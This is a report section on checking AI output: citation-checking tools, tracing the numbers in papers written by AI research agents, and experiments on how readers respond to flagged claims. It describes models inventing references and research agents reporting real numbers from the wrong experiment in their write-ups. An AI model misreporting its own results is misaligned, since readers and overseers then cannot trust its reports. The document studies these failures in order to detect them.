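Experiments can measure the share of references that models invent. Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they produced. Even a rate of 20% would justify looking up every reference. But those studies tested models without authors to catch mistakes, and newer AI tools often search the web for references, so the current rate may be much lower.

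### The steps of a citation check

Citations suit type flags better than any other kind of claim. They have a recognisable format, so a program can find them without understanding the text. There are also registers of court decisions and publications, so a checker can usually establish whether the source exists. No register lists true causal claims. A full check has four steps:

1. **Extract** each reference from the document and identify its title, authors, year and identifier.
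2. **Match** these details against databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex.
3. **Resolve** the identifier and confirm that it leads to the same work.
4. **Read** the source and decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Toolkits such as *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) automate the first two steps, but extraction errors can make the results wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced. The program had extracted the references from PDFs and joined identifiers to the text that followed them. İlter's November correction, based on the papers' source files, identified 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged was fabricated. That audit had also extracted nothing from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated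 references.

Matching references to real papers and resolving their identifiers fail when an invented reference borrows from a real one. Nine of the 13 fabricated references combined parts of real publications with invented authors and an altered title or venue. One cited Self-Refine, a well-known paper, with the correct preprint number but an invented author list and extra words in the title. Looking up the number would have seemed to confirm the reference. The automated search put 49 references in its most suspicious categories, but only five of them were fabricated. The other eight fabricated references looked like imperfect matches to real papers.

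Other checkers have the same weakness. All six fabrications that *Hallucination Detector* (2026) missed had titles nearly identical to those of real papers, and for four of them the program had matched the authors' names poorly or failed to extract them. *CiteCheck* (2026) sends a reference to a second AI reviewer if its identifier is real but doesn't match its title.

The text of a reference can also make it look suspicious before anyone searches for it. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models and trained a small classifier on the text of the references alone. Its AUC was 0.88, and 0.83 on citations from models excluded from its training data. A program could use such scores to decide which citations to look up first.

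The last step is the hardest to automate. *MuninAI* (2026) notes that recent research distinguishes between whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. All the lookups above check only whether the source exists. The lawyer's citations in *Leiske v. Kidd* would have passed because the cases were real, and someone had to read the decisions to find the error.

### False alarms from citation checkers

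Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from wrong titles to works that nobody could trace. The last three columns are calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Problems caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Share flagged | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
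| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 65% | 47% | 1.5 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 63% | 48% | 1.5 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 55% | 51% | 1.6 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 74% | 31% | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 37% | 47% | 1.5 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but wrongly flagged half of the sound references. HalRef did no better than picking references at random. The tools' precision was also inflated because nearly a third of the references were bad. If only 2% were bad, Hallucinator's precision would fall from 51% to about 4%. The sample is small, and most of the bad references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change.

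False alarms create a lot of work in a search for invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 candidates from computing-education papers, and manual checking confirmed that 30 of them, or 6%, were invented. The confirmation rule was conservative, so some of the others may also have been fake.

Language models can catch more bad references than these tools, even without looking anything up. On HALLMARK, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, checking whether the DOI resolved caught 22% of bad references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% from memory, but it also wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. If 2% of references were bad, about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

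Some models treat unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references in the main test, but 76% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Many of those papers were too recent to be in its training data. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have later training data, showed no such increase.

Giving a model access to databases can increase false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 with lookups caught 99% of bad references, but its false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 43%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details conflict with the record, and sending other doubtful references to a person.

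Their best system ran a rule-based program first and passed only the uncertain references to Sonnet 4.6. It caught 99% of bad references with a false-alarm rate of 4%, so if 2% of references were bad, about one in three flagged references would be bad. These figures are a best case because the team developed the program alongside the benchmark.

*CiteAudit* (2026) tested how well models detect fake references. GPT-5.2 never flagged a real reference but missed many fakes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the most fakes but also flagged many real references.

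### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Figures are as easy to spot as citations, but looking them up is much less useful. In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues studied papers by AI research agents, programs that run experiments and write up the results. The papers came from a benchmark that publishes each agent's working files, so the team could try to trace every number to the experiment that produced it.

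People labelled 211 numerical results and could trace 158 to the right source. Of the other 53, only six had no possible source in the agent's files. The remaining 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as a mean, or the result of one run reported as the average of three. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of the extra operations in a quantum circuit, but in the agent's files 1.57 was a time in seconds.

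A simple lookup, which accepts any number that occurs in the files, accepted 50 of the 53 untraceable claims. It can't catch a misattributed number, because that number is in the files by definition. It also often accepts wrong numbers, because the files contain so many values. When the team slightly altered the reported numbers, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

The team's stricter checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to it in the file:

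score = shared words ÷ (√(words in either place) × √(words in the paper's context))

If the paper's context has eight relevant words and the file entry has four, three of which are shared, there are nine different words in all and the score is 3 ÷ (3 × 2.83), or 0.35. The checker certifies a claim if it scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different numbers. The decoys guard against chance matches in files full of similar values.

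One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, which passed because it matched a file entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each claim with the three most likely file entries. In the next table, a claim counts as flagged if the method did not accept it. The figures are calculated from the published counts for all 211 claims.

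| Method | Claims flagged | Untraceable among them | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 3 | 3 | 100% | 6% | 4.0 |
| Strict checker | 126 | 46 | 37% | 87% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42 | 34 | 81% | 64% | 3.2 |

A type flag for figures would have marked all 211 claims, giving a lift of 1. The simple lookup had the highest lift but missed almost all the untraceable claims. The strict checker wrongly accepted only 7 of the 53 untraceable claims, but most of the claims it flagged were traceable. After adjusting for its sampling, the team estimated that the checker certified only about a third of traceable claims. Its flags therefore mean "not confirmed" and shouldn't count as evidence of an error.

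Among the 129 claims that the team had not used to tune any method, Opus 5.5 recognised 97% of the traceable ones. Across all 211 claims, it accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source, which is the most common kind of error here and the one the model is worst at catching.

The two methods work best together. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable. Flagging the other 77 claims would catch 34 of the 35 untraceable ones, but a person would still have to check 60% of the 129 claims.

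Checking only the most important numbers can give a false impression of the others. The benchmark's own AI judge examined a few headline values in each paper and rated the Opus 5.5 agent almost as highly as OpenAI's sol-5.6. But the strict checker certified only 14% of the Opus agent's numbers, compared with 63% for sol-5.6. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the Opus agent reported its headline results more carefully than the rest, though they haven't tested this with enough labelled claims.

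These results come from one benchmark in computational science, so misattribution may be less common elsewhere. The check also requires having the files, and a reader who gets a percentage from a chatbot usually has no record of where it came from. For research agents, the team recommends inserting numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them, which would prevent most of these errors.

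### Products already in use

Legal products have the advantage that their output can be checked against real court records, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI-written legal work this way. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the organisation, Hicks (2026) says that AI's mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Court records can show whether a case exists, but recognising a harmful argument takes legal judgement. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, PelAIkan, and attaches some of its reports to cases in the database.

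AI tools still make errors when they have access to real sources. A 2025 evaluation cited by the UNC Law Library found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, attaches sources to its answers so that users can check them. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that Haus Research tested 1,826 of these citations, all for factual claims about technology companies. About 35% led to pages that would not open or that contained none of the cited figures. The test probably understates the problem, because a page can contain the right number in the wrong context, as the research agents' files did.

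Fact-checkers have similar products, such as the start-up's classifier that Amatya and colleagues tested on debates, which was precise but missed most check-worthy sentences.

The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automatic reference checker on submissions for 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without reviewing them. Its organisers reported a significant false-alarm rate. Because each flag is in effect an accusation against a named author, Kim and colleagues recommend using flags only to decide which references a person should examine.

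## What people do when claims are flagged

Only experiments with readers, not a detector's accuracy, can show how many flags people follow up. Most of these experiments have tested marks on text that is probably wrong or that the model was unsure of. Nobody seems to have tested type flags, which mark a claim only for the kind of claim it is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI and found none that compared one kind of content with another, such as figures with descriptions. The earlier example assumed that readers follow up 30% of type flags, and that number is still a guess.

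Two results in the review suggest what a type flag might do. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors on three kinds of task. A type flag points to particular content, as those descriptions do, but like the warning, it appears in nearly every answer and usually marks something true.

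Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A reader can doubt a claim without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer. By that measure, a flag that made readers doubt a claim but didn't lead them to find the error would look the same as a flag nobody noticed.

### Coloured numbers in an AI search tool

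The closest test of flagging figures is in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). They first measured what people do without flags. Ninety people recruited online compared pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5.

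On four easy comparisons, people using the AI tool and people using the search engine both chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On the fifth, the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one vehicle, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who got a wrong answer from the tool went back to query the figure. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the wrong figure was abnormally small for such a large vehicle, so even an odd-looking number evidently doesn't prompt a check by itself.

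The second experiment, with another 120 people, added colour highlighting. Participants made three comparisons with an AI tool built on GPT-3, which gave everyone the same text in reply to the same query. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlights, with every other measurement in green. The researchers supplied the model with the true measurements for every query except the first one in the last comparison. On that query, the model often made mistakes and gave them low probabilities.

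On that last comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the group with red highlights and 58% of the group with red and green. The improvement came from extra queries. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once, 2 out of 19 without colours asked a useful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 2 out of 19 when it was wrong. With colours, 5 out of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 out of 31 when it was wrong. The red marks therefore raised the follow-up rate on wrong answers from about 11% to 48%, but about half of the people who saw a wrong answer with colours still didn't ask a useful follow-up question.

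The experiment used a confidence flag restricted to one type of claim. A type flag would have marked the numbers in all three comparisons alike, without showing that those in the last one were more doubtful. To separate the effect of marking numbers from the effect of showing confidence, the experiment would have needed a fourth group that saw every number in a single neutral colour. If that group had also made more follow-up queries, part of the benefit would have come from drawing attention to numbers.

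The design also favoured the confidence flag, because the researchers had arranged for low probabilities to coincide with errors. In the ChatGPT biographies described earlier, low word probability was only slightly better than chance at picking out false text. The 53% and 58% are therefore closer to what colours could achieve with a good signal than to what they would probably achieve in a product that uses raw word probabilities.

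### Highlights from an accurate error detector

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested marking likely errors for readers. Twelve people read AI-written answers about the internal documents of an invented company, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. They had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions, and they could open the documents by clicking a button. The researchers had planted up to two errors in each answer, a claim that contradicted the documents and a claim that the documents didn't mention.

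GPT-5 then labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the documents. Each participant used four displays based on these labels, for 20 answers each, which made 960 trials in all.

| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unverifiable sentences | 87.5% |
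| Two colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly beat plain text. The extra gain from a second colour could be due to chance, and people took about 11% longer with two colours than with one. Explanations brought no measurable benefit, although the study was too small to rule one out. Participants still tended to rank the displays with more information as more useful, so a company that chose a design based on what users said they liked would probably add the explanations.

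The detector was unusually accurate. It labeled 96.5% of 605 sentences correctly, flagging all 104 sentences with planted errors and 19 correct ones. Its precision was 85% and its lift about 5, and it flagged roughly one sentence per answer. The task was also easier than most, because GPT-5 had written the material and had the source documents to compare it with. Participants still got about one question in eight wrong, even though every planted error was flagged.

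### Marks that did not improve accuracy

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested marks of model uncertainty on harder questions. They recruited 192 Americans, most of them university graduates and none with medical jobs, to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of these prepared answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

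The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48. One saw no uncertainty marks. Another saw a bar showing the model's self-reported uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with self-reported uncertainty for each supporting or opposing argument. The last group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for less probable words.

| Marks on | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
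|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | No clear change | No clear change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Words | 73% | No clear change | No clear change | 65% |

The red words increased agreement with the AI, although a warning should reduce it. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. These changes roughly cancelled out, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

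People searched the web less when the AI's reasoning steps were marked. They searched on 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong. The group without marks searched on 34% of questions overall, with no clear difference between right and wrong answers. The marks may therefore have mainly reduced searches when there was no error to find. However, this more selective searching didn't lead to more correct answers.

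One reason is that the questions were hard to check. A participant who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right. The uncertainty scores may also have been poor, since the researchers left them uncorrected to match what users of current systems would see. Several participants noticed that the AI's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers.

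PaperTrail, an interface for researchers who use AI to summarise scientific papers, flags claims that lack support instead of showing model uncertainty. It splits a chatbot's answers into claims and compares them with the claims and evidence in the papers. It then shows which of the chatbot's claims have no support and what its answers left out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested the interface with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant questioned a chatbot about four papers on Mars exploration, then edited an AI-written draft of about 300 words. They did this once with PaperTrail and once with an interface that only cited sources.

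Participants' trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. But they edited the draft about as much with either one, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means leaving the draft unchanged. Many mentioned time pressure. The measure is also crude, because it counts changed words whether or not the changes correct errors. Someone who checked a sentence and found it correct would get the same score as someone who never checked it.

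Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson. In it, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, or advice that only implied an answer. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly.

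The experiments where marks helped differ from the others in two ways. The marks on SUV measurements and company documents nearly always coincided with real errors, and people could check a marked claim with one more query or a look at the documents. On the medical questions, the marks were less reliable and a careful search often failed. A type flag often meets only the second condition, because the citations and figures it marks are often easy to look up but most of the claims it marks are true.

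### What to show next to a flag

A flagging layer can also give readers a way to check a claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three options in an experiment with 162 Americans recruited online. Participants judged 15 details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

One group could read the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, chosen by a standard search formula. The third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The researchers described this model as a different AI checking the answer, but they had prompted it to justify the answer it was given. Even so, its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong answers.

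The last two columns of the table follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the details in each group were wrong.

| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Details accepted | Wrong details caught | Right details rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

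People who were shown explanations worked fastest but missed most of the errors. Their overall accuracy was 81%, not significantly below the other groups' 83% and 86%, because they accepted nearly all the correct details. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a display helps people catch errors, since a reader who accepted everything would be 98% accurate if only 2% of a product's claims were false.

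The passages cut the time people took by more than a quarter without clearly reducing accuracy, although they led people to reject more correct details. The choice of evidence made no clear difference to accuracy on simple details such as a place or a technology. This is encouraging for type flags on names and places, since a short passage is often enough to check them. The choice mattered more for lists and summaries, where people given the full article were more accurate than those given explanations.

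Other experiments give reasons to be wary of explanations. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's justification. Blanchard and colleagues report that in a larger experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

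Readers may also rely on explanations instead of checking claims themselves. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, people opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers when they saw only two-coloured highlights, and 9 times when the highlights came with explanations. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some participants said the explanations saved effort or let them answer immediately. A flag that links to the relevant passage also saves effort, but the reader still has to compare the passage with the claim.

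### Unmarked text and false reassurance

When some claims in an answer are flagged, readers may assume that the others have passed a check and so be more likely to accept unflagged errors. A direct test would compare how often people catch an unflagged false claim with and without flags elsewhere in the answer. None of these experiments did this. Spatharioti and colleagues included a group that saw only red marks, but they didn't measure how people responded to unmarked wrong numbers. In the main experiment by Kamei and colleagues, the detector had marked every planted error.

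After their main experiment, Kamei and colleagues gave the same 12 people 20 more answers with two-coloured highlights and reversed the labels on ten of them. Participants knew that the highlights could be wrong. They answered 78.6% of questions correctly when the labels were reversed and 90.0% when they were not.

The result with reversed labels suggests that bad highlights do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from unmarked errors, because reversing the labels can both hide real errors and cast doubt on true sentences. The answers with reversed labels may also have been harder, since the researchers didn't assign the reversals at random to matched answers. People scored 78.6% with reversed labels, close to the 78.1% that people scored without highlights in the main experiment. If the questions were about equally difficult, the reversed labels removed the benefit of highlighting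 but left people no worse off than with plain text.

The SUV experiment gives slight evidence that colours don't falsely reassure people. When the AI's answer was right, and its numbers were therefore mostly green or unmarked, 5 of the 24 people in the coloured groups asked a follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 in the plain-text group. But the samples are very small, and so few people checked the plain-text answer that colours could hardly have reduced checking.

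The red words in the medical experiment seem to have had the opposite effect. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on individual words reassure people about the answer as a whole. One possible reason is that a few red words make the unshaded ones look safe. Reassurance was explicit in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where people who believed that a second AI had checked the details missed about 60% of the errors, while those who had the full article missed 26%. A green tick from an error detector could similarly lead people to overlook the errors that the detector missed.

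Whether flags help despite false reassurance depends on how much the reader would have checked without them. The share of errors that someone checks is

share checked = recall × follow-up on flagged errors + (1 − recall) × checking of unflagged errors

Suppose a flag marks 40% of errors, about the share of wrong words in the ChatGPT biographies that were names, dates or numbers. If readers check 48% of the flagged errors, as in the SUV experiment, and nothing else because they wrongly trust everything unflagged, they check 19% of all errors. That is still an improvement for people who would check 11% without flags.

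The same flag can harm a careful reader. Suppose a reader would check 56% of errors without flags. With flags, 40% of errors are flagged and the reader follows up 90% of those, which covers 36% of all errors. The reader must still check a third of the unflagged errors to match the original 56%. False reassurance is therefore a bigger danger for an editor or a lawyer than for someone who rarely checks anything.

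One advantage of a type flag is that its rule is easy to state. A note such as "figures and citations are marked; nothing has been checked" would explain what the unmarked text means. An error detector can't be described as simply, because it has assessed the unmarked claims and found nothing wrong with them. But nobody has tested whether readers would notice or remember the note.

### Too many marks

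Conversely, too many flags may cause readers to stop paying attention. The experiments' evidence for this is mostly limited to comments about clutter. Some participants in the medical experiment said that red words guided their attention, but others called them "visual noise" and found the text harder to read. Villavicencio and colleagues had anticipated this and provided a control that hid the marks on words below a chosen level of uncertainty. In early trials for the SUV experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues found that schemes with more than two colours were less effective than those with one or two.

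The NASA researchers also rated PaperTrail less usable than the simpler interface (4.48 compared with 5.05). Each participant had only about 20 minutes with the interface, so Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people might get used to the extra information over time, though they might also learn to ignore it.

A better layout may reduce the problem. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write short essays on policy questions with a chatbot that cited its sources. They compared four ways of showing the sources: in a list that opened on request, on cards that appeared when the user pointed at a citation, at the foot of the answer, or in a sidebar level with the text that cited them. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others for critical thinking, which was graded by an automatic system, and for combining evidence. The rules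 required everyone to cite at least four sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have used the sources voluntarily.

Clutter affects a reader immediately, whereas fatigue builds up with repeated false alarms. None of these experiments measured fatigue. The SUV experiment with colours had three comparisons, and the medical one had eight questions and took about 24 minutes. The 12 people who read about the invented company worked through 100 answers, but the researchers varied the order of the main displays so that fatigue wouldn't distort the comparison.

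Their participants also had little reason to stop trusting the highlights, because 85% of the highlighted sentences contained errors. In the earlier example where 2% of claims are false, about 4% of the claims flagged by type are false. A reader who checked 20 of those flags would have a 44% chance of finding no errors. The experiments that found a benefit from marks can't show whether people would keep checking after finding none.

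People also have limited time to check claims. The average ChatGPT reply in *WildClaims* had 11 check-worthy claims by the broadest criterion tested. If each took 33 seconds to check, as in the group that received ready-made passages, checking them all would take six minutes. With full articles, it would take more than eight. Few people will spend that long on a casual question, so if a product marked every such claim, readers would still have to choose which ones to check.

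### How often people check without a flag

The most widely quoted figures on verification come from business surveys. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work as a result. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content (27% in Germany).

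Both figures, as Ryser and colleagues report them, count people rather than answers, so they don't show what share of answers people check or whether they check the ones that matter most. Someone who verifies every medical claim but no film recommendations might reasonably say they don't check regularly. The surveys also rely on people's own accounts of their habits.

In the winter of 2024–25, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, and asked those who used AI about their experiences. Most respondents (82%) knew about hallucinations, and 68% said they had encountered one. Yet 49% said that hallucinations hadn't changed their trust in the technology, while 31% said they had lost a lot of trust. Two people lost trust during the survey, apparently after seeing its example of a hallucination.

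Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which probably reached people who knew more about AI than average. However, they consider their sample representative of people with similar cultural backgrounds.

Some respondents already applied a kind of check-worthiness test. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, such as when studying, working or making an important decision. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70–80% trust when the information had to be correct. This reasoning matches the rule that weighs the harm of an error against the effort of checking, but people can apply it only to claims they think of questioning.

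People often don't think to question a plausible claim. Among respondents who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% by intuition or common sense. Neither method would expose a well-written false citation. One respondent who hadn't noticed any hallucinations said, "I can't rule out being affected". The share who had encountered one is at least 68%, because some of the other respondents may have believed a hallucination without noticing it.

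Records of what people do are more reliable than people's own descriptions, and they show widely varying rates of checking. Without colours, only 11% of the people who asked the AI tool for a complete SUV comparison asked a useful follow-up question. In the medical experiment, participants without uncertainty marks opened a link on 56% of questions and searched the web on 34%. People may check more when the subject is health, but the medical experiment also encouraged checking, because the links and search panel were prominent and participants had to report which sources they had used after each question. Its two figures may therefore be higher than they would be for people using a chatbot at home.

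Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of activity logs by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who inserted plausible false statements into a model's responses. The 77 participants used the model to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task. Some hesitated over false information but accepted it anyway, while others never paused. A flag might have prompted those who hesitated to check the information.
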